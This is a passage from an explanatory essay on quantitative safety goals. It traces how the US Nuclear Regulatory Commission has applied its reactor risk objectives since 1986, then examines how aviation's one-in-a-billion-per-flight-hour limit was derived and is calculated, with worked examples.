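Counting accidents per century also makes it easier to see when the goal has been missed. If core damage accidents average one per century, the chance of two or more within 30 years is less than 4 percent. Two such accidents at US plants by 2016 would therefore have been fairly strong evidence that the country was missing Bernthal's goal. They would have been much weaker evidence of whether it was meeting the QHOs if, as at Three Mile Island, the containments had held and nobody nearby had died.

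## How the NRC has used the goals since 1986

The 1986 policy statement left open how the NRC's staff should apply the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), its two limits on the risk of death near a plant. The staff proposed a plan in January 1987, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) found it unsuitable. According to the NRC's history of the goals, the ACRS wanted the staff to use the QHOs to judge the regulations rather than individual plants. The staff would use risk studies of particular plants as a sample, and the rules would be considered strict enough if plants that obeyed them all generally met the goals. The Commission supported this approach in November 1987 but did not settle the details until June 1990.

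### The 1990 decision

On 15 June 1990, the Commission told its staff that a core damage probability below one in 10,000 per reactor-year "appears to be a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules meant to prevent accidents. It also accepted that the containments of evolutionary designs, new reactors that improved on existing ones, should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents.

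Together, these two figures allow one containment failure after core damage per 100,000 reactor-years. That is ten times the frequency the Commission's 1986 guideline allowed for large releases of radioactivity, which was one per million reactor-years. The Commission wanted the new figures to be consistent with the guideline, but they are consistent only if at most one in ten containment failures releases a large amount.

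The Commission also warned its staff not to set the containment figure in a way that discouraged preventing core melts. Suppose, for example, that in a million reactor-years a design would have 90 slow core melts, in which containment fails 5 percent of the time, and 10 fast ones, in which it fails half the time. Containment then fails in 9.5 of the 100 melts, which meets the objective. If a design change prevents 81 of the 90 slow melts, containment failures drop to about 5.5. But only 19 melts remain, so containment now fails in 29 percent of them, and the safer design misses the objective.

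For this reason among others, the Commission was willing to consider a deterministic test instead. In 1993 it approved one for a later group of designs, to complement the one-in-ten figure. Under this test, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accident conditions.

The Commission refused to turn any of these numbers into licensing requirements. Although plants appeared to do better than the QHOs required in the sample of risk studies it had reviewed, the Commission decided that the results were too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. Later that month, it also declined to adopt a core damage figure of 10⁻⁵ for advanced designs, though it applauded manufacturers for choosing that target themselves.

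### How NUREG-1150 showed its uncertainties

In December 1990 the NRC published the final version of *Severe Accident Risks: An Assessment for Five U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1150). The analysts asked panels of experts for probability distributions over the most important uncertain inputs, such as the pressure at which a containment would break. They then repeated the calculation many times for each plant, drawing a different combination of input values each time. The spread of the results showed how much the uncertain inputs mattered, and NUREG-1150 reports it as a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the median and mean marked.

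The results for Surry 1, one of the two reactors in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, are an example. "Internal events" are accidents that begin with equipment failures or human errors inside the plant.

| Cause of core damage at Surry, per reactor-year | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 6.8×10⁻⁶ | 2.3×10⁻⁵ | 4.0×10⁻⁵ | 1.3×10⁻⁴ |
| Earthquakes, using Livermore's hazard estimates | 3.9×10⁻⁷ | 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 4.4×10⁻⁴ |
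| Earthquakes, using EPRI's hazard estimates | 3.0×10⁻⁷ | 6.1×10⁻⁶ | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |

Two groups, one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one at the utilities' research institute EPRI, had estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake the site. The analysts reported the results of both instead of averaging them. Adding the means for internal events and earthquakes gives 1.6×10⁻⁴ with Livermore's estimates and 6.5×10⁻⁵ with EPRI's. The plant meets the benchmark of 10⁻⁴ only with EPRI's estimates, and neither total includes fires.

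The two groups' medians for earthquakes differ by a factor of only 2.5, while their means differ by nearly five. Most of the dispute was about very strong, very rare earthquakes, for which there was the least evidence. Averaging the two distributions would have given a single verdict but hidden that it depended on which group the reader believed. The separate rows support the Commission's reluctance to license plants by such numbers, though they cover only the disagreements that somebody thought to model.

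### Adequate protection has no number

In 1990 the Commission kept the legal standard of "adequate protection" separate from the safety goals. Adequate protection is a case-by-case finding about one plant at one site, made in light of all the regulations, while the goals apply to plants in general. In a 1997 memorandum the Commission added that a plant complying with the NRC's requirements is presumed to provide adequate protection unless new information reveals, for example, an unforeseen hazard.

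A plant with a calculated core damage frequency (CDF) of 2×10⁻⁴ could therefore be legal, while one with a CDF of 10⁻⁶ could be in breach of its licence if its owner had skipped required inspections.

The distinction also determines when cost matters. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) describes when the NRC can impose an upgrade on an existing plant. If the plant needs the upgrade for adequate protection, the NRC must require it whatever the cost. If the plant is already adequately protected, the NRC can require the upgrade only if it would increase safety substantially and the benefit justifies the cost. An upgrade that brings a plant back into line with its licence or the rules is exempt from both conditions.

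In 1998 the ACRS suggested that the Commission give each objective an upper limit as well as a goal, as the committee had proposed in 1980. A plant above the upper limit would need immediate action. Travers, the head of the NRC's staff, replied that the rules on upgrades already created three such regions. They do, but they don't contain the numerical upper limit the ACRS wanted. Travers argued that a risk estimate could not replace the judgement about adequate protection, which also considers the quality of a plant's design, construction, maintenance and operation. Many of those things affect the true risk but appear only crudely in the calculation, so this is a good reason not to accept a badly run plant because its CDF is low. It is a weaker reason for having no upper limit, because the NRC could require a plant to meet the limit and also be judged adequately safe.

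### Why nobody defined a large release

The 1986 guideline of less than one large release per million reactor-years did not define a large release. In 1989 the staff suggested counting any release that could kill someone outside the plant soon afterwards. The Commission wanted a definition that did not depend on the site, so the staff proposed calculating the amount of radioactivity that could cause at least one early death near a typical plant.

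The staff found that this was much stricter than the QHO for early deaths, which limits the average risk to people within a mile to 5×10⁻⁷ per year. If 1,000 people live there and a release kills one of them, the average person's chance of dying in it is one in 1,000. At one such release per million reactor-years, the average risk is 10⁻⁹ per year, or 1/500 of the QHO limit. In 1990 the Commission had believed that the guideline was within a factor of ten of its health objectives. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition of a large release, combined with the rate of one in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives.

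The ACRS pointed out that a definition would either replace the existing goals with a stricter one or, if the staff adjusted it to match them, add nothing. The Commission ended the work in June 1993.

Analysts still needed a measure that was easier to calculate than deaths, and in 1995 EPRI introduced the large early release frequency (LERF). The NRC's version covers significant releases that could cause early health effects and that happen before people nearby have effectively evacuated. From existing risk studies, the staff estimated that a LERF below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would ensure that a plant met the QHO for early deaths. This implies that the average person within a mile has at most a 5 percent chance of dying in such a release, since 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ equals the QHO limit of 5×10⁻⁷. The new figure was ten times higher than the abandoned one, but the staff derived it from the health objective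 rather than choosing a round number first and then trying to define a release to match it.

### Upgrades and licence changes

The NRC refused to license plants by their CDF, but it began to base decisions on changes in CDF. Since 1995 the staff has used the change in mean CDF to screen compulsory upgrades that go beyond adequate protection. A reduction of at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year clearly counts as the "substantial" increase in safety that the rules require. Smaller reductions can also qualify, and the staff gives them more attention if the containment would fail early, or radioactivity would bypass it, in more than one in ten core damage accidents. The staff then compares the benefits with the costs.

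A plant whose CDF is already below 10⁻⁴ cannot reduce it by 10⁻⁴, so it is harder for the NRC to demand improvements once a plant has met the benchmark. The benchmark, which the Commission would not impose as a requirement, therefore partly benefits plant owners.

Owners also ask for changes, such as testing a pump less often. By 1995 most had carried out risk studies of their plants, of varying quality, after the NRC asked them to look for weaknesses, and they wanted to use the results. The ACRS advised in 1996 that the QHOs were impractical for routine decisions about single plants and that CDF and LERF should take their place. The NRC set out the method in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, first issued in 1998. It sorts proposals by the calculated increase in CDF per reactor-year:

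- Below 10⁻⁶, the NRC will normally consider the change without a detailed calculation of the plant's total CDF.
- Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, it will consider the change if the total is below 10⁻⁴.
- Above 10⁻⁵, it will not normally consider the change.

The corresponding figures for LERF are ten times lower. The borders are not sharp, and reviewers examine a proposal more closely as it approaches one. Even if the increase is small, the change must comply with the regulations, preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

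The two sets of thresholds can leave equipment neither required nor protected from removal. Suppose a backup pump lowers a plant's CDF by 5×10⁻⁶. The NRC would struggle to justify requiring a plant without the pump to install one, since the benefit is a twentieth of what clearly counts as substantial. Yet a plant that already has the pump might get permission to remove it. The other conditions in the guide may prevent the removal, but the CDF thresholds alone would not.

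### When a difference is more reliable than a total

Using changes in CDF makes sense if analysts can calculate a change more accurately than the total. Often they can. Split the CDF into A, the rate of accidents that have nothing to do with the proposed change, and B, the rate of those that do. If the change raises B to B′, the increase is

$$(A + B') - (A + B) = B' - B$$

and A disappears. Suppose the analyst knows only that A is somewhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, mostly because of doubts about earthquakes. Testing a pump less often would raise B from 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁶. The total CDF is then uncertain by almost a factor of nine, but the increase is 2×10⁻⁶ wherever in that range A lies. The disagreement between Livermore and EPRI would not affect a decision about a pump that does nothing in an earthquake.

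The cancellation works only for errors in A. If the analyst's estimate of how often the plant needs the pump is ten times too low, the calculated increase is also ten times too low. The percentage change in B would still be right, but the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174 are absolute numbers.

Common-cause failures can make a change to a plant much riskier. Suppose a plant needs its two backup pumps once in 100 years, the core melts if both fail, and the owner wants to test them half as often. Less frequent testing would double each pump's chance of failure from 1 to 2 percent. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004, and the CDF rises by 3×10⁻⁶, which is in the middle band, where the NRC will consider the request. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both rises from about 0.0011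 to 0.0023. The CDF then rises by about 1.2×10⁻⁵, and the NRC would normally turn the request down.

A difference is least reliable when the change affects something the model leaves out. If the risk study does not cover fires and the owner removes a fire barrier, the calculated increase is zero. According to Travers, the guide's users must consider uncertainty in the inputs, the model and the model's completeness.

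Ten changes that each raise the CDF by 9×10⁻⁷ would all fall in the lowest band, but together they would raise it by 9×10⁻⁶. In the guide, the NRC therefore asks for the cumulative effect of past changes. The middle band is open only to plants with a total CDF below 10⁻⁴. For requests in that band, the NRC still relies on the absolute value that it considered too uncertain for licensing, but only as one of several conditions.

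### A policy statement that has not changed

In 2000 the staff recommended updating the policy statement to match these practices. Travers wanted to add that the safety goals "are not limits, but something to strive to attain". He also wanted to make the prevention of severe core damage a qualitative goal and keep 10⁻⁴ as a subsidiary figure. He warned that making the number itself a safety goal could create a stricter standard than the QHOs for most plants.

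The proposal had little support outside the agency. At a workshop in November 1999, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that existing risk studies were valid and feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. Industry representatives thought the old statement worked well and objected to giving the subsidiary figures a higher status. The Commission approved some of the staff's ideas in 2000 but rejected the finished text in 2001. It told the staff to propose a more significant revision after making more progress on using risk in regulation.

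The NRC also considered whether to add a goal for contaminated land, which can be a major harm even if nobody dies. In 2000 the staff advised against a numerical goal because the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. After the Fukushima accident, the staff offered the Commission the option of exploring a new policy on property damage. Most of the ACRS favoured that option, but in March 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

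The NRC had not revised the 1986 policy statement as of August 2025 and was still citing it in March 2026. At one NRC meeting, an ACRS working group invited former commissioner George Apostolakis to speak about the goals. The group's chair described its work on the QHOs as very preliminary.

### Part 53

The most important recent change came through new licensing rules. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to create a framework that would suit any reactor technology. The older rules assume reactors cooled by ordinary water, and CDF has the same limitation. In a molten salt reactor, for example, the fuel may already be liquid, so it is unclear what "core damage" would mean. The QHOs are an obvious alternative because the risk of death to people nearby means the same thing for every design.

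The NRC's staff therefore proposed including the QHOs among several standards in the new rules. The commissioners rejected this on 4 March 2024, according to an NRC presentation, and told the staff to have each applicant propose its own measure of the plant's overall risk. The final rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026 as Part 53 of the agency's regulations. Applicants may use Part 53 or the older licensing routes, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

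The QHOs did not become binding. The relevant section, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, contains no number. It requires the applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives". A comprehensive risk metric measures the plant's overall risk, for example as the average neighbour's yearly risk of early death. The risk performance objective is the value it is compared with, such as 5×10⁻⁷. The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety".

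In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) called the QHOs one acceptable approach and left applicants free to propose others. An existing industry method that the NRC has endorsed for advanced reactors adds up the risks from all the accidents considered and applies the QHO limits per plant-year. The unit matters for plants with many small reactors because neighbours are exposed to the risk from all of them. If a plant has 12 reactors, each with an accident rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, its rate per plant-year is 12 times as high.

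Part 53 partly reverses the decision of 1990. Applicants who use the new route must set an objective for overall risk and show that their plant meets it, but the rule leaves the figure to them and the NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) described the proposed requirement as a departure from earlier uses of risk metrics. The NRC still regards the metric as only one part of the case for adequate protection. Risk assessment was largely complementary under the older rules, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), but under Part 53 it is central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning. Another section of the rule in the eCFR requires owners to keep the risk analysis up to date as the plant changes.

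Commenters objected to the draft rule for different reasons. One wanted the rule to include the QHOs to protect public health, while another called the new requirement a back-door way of restoring them. One wanted to exempt plants whose worst accidents would give a person at the site boundary a dose of less than 1 rem. Others asked the NRC to move the requirement into non-binding guidance. The NRC refused, saying this would remove a foundation of the framework and make licensing less predictable.

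Some commenters objected to the words "risk performance objective". One argued that regulators can measure performance, whereas a risk is a calculated number. Two others thought it incongruous to mix estimated frequencies with criteria that depend on observation. The NRC replied that its earlier policy papers had used such terms for both measurable and calculable outcomes. The commenters had still identified a real difference, because inspectors can measure how often a pump fails to start but cannot observe whether a neighbour's risk is 5×10⁻⁷ or 5×10⁻⁶ per year.

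The most common practical complaint was that applicants would not know what the NRC would accept. The NRC had taken years to develop its goals, and a company would have to devise and defend a new one within a single application. One commenter thought that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group, predicts that most applicants will use established benchmarks, creating an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one. The NRC denies that the QHOs will become a requirement in practice. In August 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on the approaches its staff would accept.

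## Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators have kept their limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour since the 1970s, whereas the NRC's Part 53 leaves applicants to propose their own risk objectives. The aviation limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on an aircraft and its occupants, such as the loss of every airspeed display while the pilots are flying in cloud. An aircraft can have many catastrophic failure conditions, so its total risk can be far above 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

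### One accident per million hours, divided by a thousand

British regulators derived the number in three steps, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance:

- In the 1960s, while setting standards for Concorde, they took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- They estimated that problems with aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of these accidents, so all such problems together should cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour.
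- They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The Concorde standard stopped at the total of 10⁻⁷. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. When they wrote the same ideas into Britain's general airworthiness requirements, they added the third step so that an engineer could assess the fuel system, for example, without waiting for the results on the flight controls.

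Other accounts start from a different accident rate. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives a rate of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, and regulators who wanted an improvement set the objective at one per 10 million. Dividing this by 100, as before, gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. In this account, the limit includes a deliberate fourfold improvement, while in the FAA's it roughly matches what aircraft were already thought to achieve.

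The assumption of 100 failure conditions is the weakest step, because the calculation for one condition does not test it. An aircraft with 300 conditions, all at the limit, would have a total rate of 3×10⁻⁷ per flight-hour. The total could also be well below 10⁻⁷, since many conditions may be much rarer than the limit allows. The FAA asks manufacturers to assess an aircraft's systems together, but it sets no numerical limit on the total.

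If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit has a 6 percent chance of happening in that fleet. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is six. The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

Vincent reports that by 2021 the European regulator planned to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The limit's assumption of 100 conditions, however, was meant for large airliners.

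### How the wording changed

Until 1970, US regulators mostly asked whether an aircraft could survive any single fault. As systems grew more complex and interdependent, the FAA changed its rules to cover combinations of faults too, and required the worst outcomes to be "extremely improbable". It first attached numbers to such terms in an advisory circular, a document that describes acceptable ways to comply with a rule.

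The FAA's circular *System Design Analysis* (1982) described extremely improbable events as "so unlikely that they need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgement required considering them. It assigned these events a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. The agency called its numerical ranges goals and treated them as overlapping, because probability estimates are inexact. It recommended an NRC handbook to readers new to fault trees.

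The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) kept the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour but redefined an extremely improbable failure condition as one that engineers do not anticipate during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. This definition is easier to apply than the 1982 wording because it specifies a fleet and a period. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities issued a nearly identical text under the same title, but added a severity category, "hazardous", just below catastrophic.

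Manufacturers that sold aircraft in both the United States and Europe had to satisfy both sets of rules. In a notice titled *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update* (1996), the FAA asked an advisory committee to reconcile them. The committee delivered its proposals in 2002, including a draft circular that engineers call the Arsenal draft. It also proposed a rule that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe, which had previously appeared only in guidance. The committee redefined a "catastrophic" failure from one that prevents continued safe flight and landing to one that causes multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

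Europe adopted the Arsenal guidance, but the FAA did not finish its own version until August 2024, when it issued a new rule and the circular known as AC 25.1309-1B. They match each level of severity with a permitted probability:

| Severity of the failure condition | Permitted probability | What the term means | Numerical range per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | May happen several times in the lives of a number of aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
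| Hazardous | Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the lives of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not anticipated in the lives of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

### The requirement has no number in it

The legal requirement is in the table's third column. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes an extremely improbable failure condition as one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of a type. The figures appear only in the circular, which does not have the force of law. The FAA calls them commonly accepted aids to engineering judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

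The limit is approximate. For a catastrophic failure condition, the FAA may accept up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as "on the order of" the limit, and sometimes more. But a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience, such as an earlier occurrence on a similar aircraft, shows that the failure can happen.

The definition and the number can give different answers because the definition depends on the size of the fleet. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the failure condition in the example above had a 6 percent chance of happening in 60 million hours, so engineers could reasonably say that they did not anticipate it. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 aircraft instead of 1,000, the chance rises to 45 percent. The design and calculated rate are the same, but engineers would find it much harder to say that they did not anticipate the failure. To keep the chance at 6 percent, the rate would have to be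 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The definition also fits the degree-of-belief reading better than the number does, because what engineers "anticipate" depends on their evidence, while a rate per flight-hour is most naturally read as a frequency. Since the definition is the legal requirement, the calculation is one piece of evidence for a judgement about what will happen to the fleet.

### Averaging over flights

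The quantity that engineers compare with 10⁻⁹ is the average probability per flight-hour. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Estimate the length of an average flight, T, and how long each phase lasts, from take-off to landing.
2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight, allowing for failures that may already be present when it starts.
3. Repeat this for every flight in the relevant period, such as the time between inspections, and take the average.
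4. Divide by the length of the average flight.

For N flights, with probability P_k on flight k, the result is

$$\frac{1}{T} \times \frac{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_N}{N}$$

The simplest case is a pair of computers that the crew tests before every flight. Suppose each fails on average once per 100,000 hours (a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour), the failures are independent, and losing both is catastrophic. On a two-hour flight, each computer has a 2×10⁻⁵ chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 4×10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by two hours gives 2×10⁻¹⁰ per flight-hour, which is one-fifth of the limit.

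Dividing the probability of failure per flight by the length of the flight makes the result depend on how airlines use the aircraft. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an article by an engineer who helped update the industry's standard methods for safety assessment, gives the example of a system that can fail only in the first half-hour of a flight, at a rate of 2×10⁻⁸ per hour, so the probability of failure is 10⁻⁸ per flight. For ten-hour flights, this is 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, which just meets the limit. For two-hour flights, it is 5×10⁻⁹, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of flight-hours.

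If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA instead wants the probability per flight divided by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. The system in the example would then be ten times over the limit on both aircraft. MathPages defends dividing by the full flight length because this keeps the risk per passenger-mile the same for aircraft that fly short and long routes. The FAA's method is better for comparing the risks of two landings, because a long cruise beforehand does not make a landing safer. But it differs from the European method, although the revision was supposed to align the two.

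### Failures that nobody notices

Some failures give no sign when they happen. A backup valve can jam, for example, and nobody will know until a mechanic tests it or the crew needs it. The FAA calls these latent failures. They are dangerous because the aircraft can make many flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic.

The danger of a hidden failure depends on how long it lasts as well as how often it occurs. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* gives the example of a hidden failure that occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in a vulnerable state, compared with 70,000 if it lasts for 10,000 flights each time.

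Suppose a catastrophe requires two faults. One is active, which means that the crew notices it immediately, and it happens at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The other is hidden, happens at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and remains until the next inspection. Just after an inspection, the hidden fault is absent. After t hours, the chance that it is present is about 10⁻⁶ × t. Since this grows in a straight line, its average over an interval of τ hours is half its final value. The average probability of the catastrophe per flight-hour is therefore

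$$10^{-5} \times \frac{10^{-6} \times \tau}{2} = 5 \times 10^{-12} \times \tau$$

To keep the failure probability at 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, mechanics need to inspect the part about every 200 hours (τ = 200). If they wait 1,000 hours, the probability is 5×10⁻⁹, five times the limit and outside the usual tolerance of a factor of three. If they never inspect it in a life of 60,000 hours, the probability is about 3×10⁻⁷.

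An average of 10⁻⁹ per hour does not show how unevenly the risk is spread. With inspections every 200 hours, the risk is about 2×10⁻⁹ per hour on the last flight before an inspection, twice the average, and close to zero on the first flight afterwards. The difference between individual aircraft is much larger. At any time, about one aircraft in 10,000 has the hidden fault, and its passengers face a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the limit. Nearly all other passengers face almost no risk from this combination.

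Specific risk is the risk on a particular flight, given the state of that aircraft. After several advisory groups had made varying recommendations on how to treat the safety of critical systems, the FAA (2006) assigned the question of specific risk to a new group. That group reported in 2010, and the FAA used its advice in the 2024 rule.

Under the new rule, manufacturers must first eliminate hidden failures as far as is practical, for example by adding a sensor that warns the crew. If a catastrophe can still result from two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, they must show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. The combination must then meet two limits in addition to the average of 10⁻⁹:

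- The rate of the hidden fault multiplied by the time between inspections must not exceed 1 in 1,000. This is roughly the chance that the fault is present on the last flight before an inspection.
- Once the hidden fault is present, the active faults that would complete the catastrophe must have a combined rate of about 10⁻⁵ per flight-hour or less.

The table applies all three tests to the example and to two other invented pairs of faults.

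| Active fault, per hour | Hidden fault, per hour | Hours between inspections | Average per flight-hour | Chance that the hidden fault is present just before inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 5,000 | Meets all three limits |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | Misses the average |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 200 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 50,000 | Active fault too frequent |
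| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 50 | Hidden fault too likely |

The last two designs would have passed a test of average risk alone. In one of them, an aircraft with the hidden fault would face a risk of 10⁻⁴ per hour. In the other, one aircraft in 50 would reach inspection with its backup already broken, and the case for safety would depend entirely on the low rate claimed for the active fault.

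The new limits reduce this unevenness but do not remove it, because an aircraft with a hidden fault may still fly with a risk 10,000 times the average limit. They also apply only to pairs of failures. In an FAA example, a hidden fault whose probability reaches 4 in 1,000 exceeds the limit if one more failure would cause a catastrophe, but is exempt if it would take two more.

### The formula in Appendix F

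In Appendix F of its 2024 circular, the FAA explains how to calculate the average. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* calls the published version incoherent and argues that the FAA rewrote a correct calculation after the public had commented on the draft, and that the rewritten version is unusable.

The complaint about the formula is justified. For a part that may already have failed before a flight, the published formula is

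$$\frac{P_{\text{prior}} + (1 - P_{\text{prior}}) \times p}{N}$$

Here P_prior is the probability that the part had failed before the flight, p is the probability that it fails during the flight if it was working at the start, and N is the number of flights in the period. The numerator is the probability that the part has failed by the end of one flight. But the FAA does not specify which flight, and dividing the probability for one flight by N does not give an average over N flights.

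If an engineer uses the last flight, the formula does have a meaning, but the wrong one for hidden failures. It gives the average chance per flight that the fault arises, rather than the chance that it is present. For the hidden fault in the example, with flights of one hour, the difference is large:

| Flights between inspections | Result of the published formula | Average chance that the fault is present |
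|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁴ |

By the formula, inspecting the part a fifth as often makes no difference.

The circular can still support a showing of compliance, although MathPages concludes that it cannot. Just above the formula, the FAA tells engineers in words to calculate the probability of the failure condition for each flight, add up the results and divide by the number of flights. This is the correct average, and it gives the 200-hour interval in the example. The mistake in the formula also matters less for catastrophic conditions, which do not stay hidden once they happen, than for major conditions, some of which can persist unnoticed for many flights.

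The confusion also predates the rewritten formula. The FAA's 2022 public draft, also titled *System Design and Analysis*, defined the measure as the number of times a failure condition is expected to "occur" divided by the total flight-hours. For a hidden failure, "occur" could mean either that it starts or that it is present, and MathPages insists on the second meaning.

The FAA's worked example of the new limits, in Appendix D, contains a smaller error. It adds the probabilities of two active faults on a 2.5-hour flight but labels the total as a rate per flight-hour. The total is 7.5×10⁻⁵ per flight, or 3×10⁻⁵ per flight-hour. Both figures are above the limit of 10⁻⁵, so the error does not change the example's conclusion.

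### Rules that no number can override

A manufacturer cannot justify a catastrophic single failure by calculating that it is rare. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft to survive. The FAA allows an exception only for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to make that case. In its 1988 circular, the FAA warned that a long record without such a failure "can never be enough".

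The ban on single failures causing a catastrophe makes the 10⁻⁹ target easier to support with evidence. To show by testing that a single part fails less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would have to run many copies of it for billions of hours in total. If a catastrophe requires two independent failures, each part can fail about once in 30,000 hours and the pair will meet the target on one-hour flights. Bench tests and airline records can support that rate.

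Manufacturers are much less able to show that the failures are independent. By 1982, the FAA had found that the most common problem in their calculations was multiplying the rates of failures that were not independent. The agency now treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of one another. The technician's repeated mistake in the nuclear example of the two diesel generators would therefore count as a single failure. Manufacturers have to search for shared causes such as a fire, a burst tyre, a common power supply or a mistake in maintenance.

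Aviation engineers search for shared causes of failure mostly through engineering argument, whereas nuclear analysts estimate a rate for common-cause failures and add it to the total. The aviation approach gives engineers a strong reason to separate systems, but even a rare shared cause can push the failure rate over the limit if they miss it. Suppose two parts each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both. Both then fail together at 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. To meet 10⁻⁹, shared causes must account for no more than one failure in 10,000.

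The FAA also leaves some hazards out of the calculation because it sees no sound way to assign them a probability. The main test does not cover emergency exits and lighting, for instance, since too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead. Separate rules cover broken engine rotors and some flight-control jams. Like the NRC in its safety goals, the FAA excludes sabotage. It deals with software errors through standards for how companies develop software.

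Human error is a larger omission. Nuclear analysts estimate how often operators make mistakes, but the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible for pilots or mechanics. Specialists instead judge, sometimes using a simulator, whether the crew will recognise a problem and can reasonably deal with it in time. If they decide that it can, the calculation may assume that the crew succeeds. Pilots who would fail one time in 100 are therefore treated as perfectly reliable, and a failure that they must correct can look 100 times less dangerous than it is. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 raised doubts about such assumptions.

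### One value instead of a distribution

An aviation safety assessment usually gives one value for each failure condition, whereas NUREG-1150 gave a range of possible rates. The FAA acknowledges that failure data are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, and it draws the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk as a wide band. But it does not ask for a distribution or say whether the value should be a mean or a median.

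It requires manufacturers to identify the assumptions, data and methods behind the value and defend each one, preferably with experience from similar parts in similar conditions. If they cannot validate an assumption that matters to the result, they must either make the analysis or the design more cautious or show that the conclusion would hold despite any plausible error.

This works well when one or two inputs are in doubt, because an inspector can ask about each. It is less suited to showing how several uncertainties combine. Suppose a catastrophe requires two faults, and the product of their median rates is 10⁻⁹. If each rate has a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is five times its median, and the two uncertainties are unrelated, the mean of the product is 2.6×10⁻⁹, which is still within the FAA's tolerance. But if the parts are of the same type, so that both rates are high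 or low together, the mean is 6.8×10⁻⁹. An engineer who reports only 10⁻⁹ would not reveal this difference, but one who reports the mean, which the NRC uses for comparison, would.

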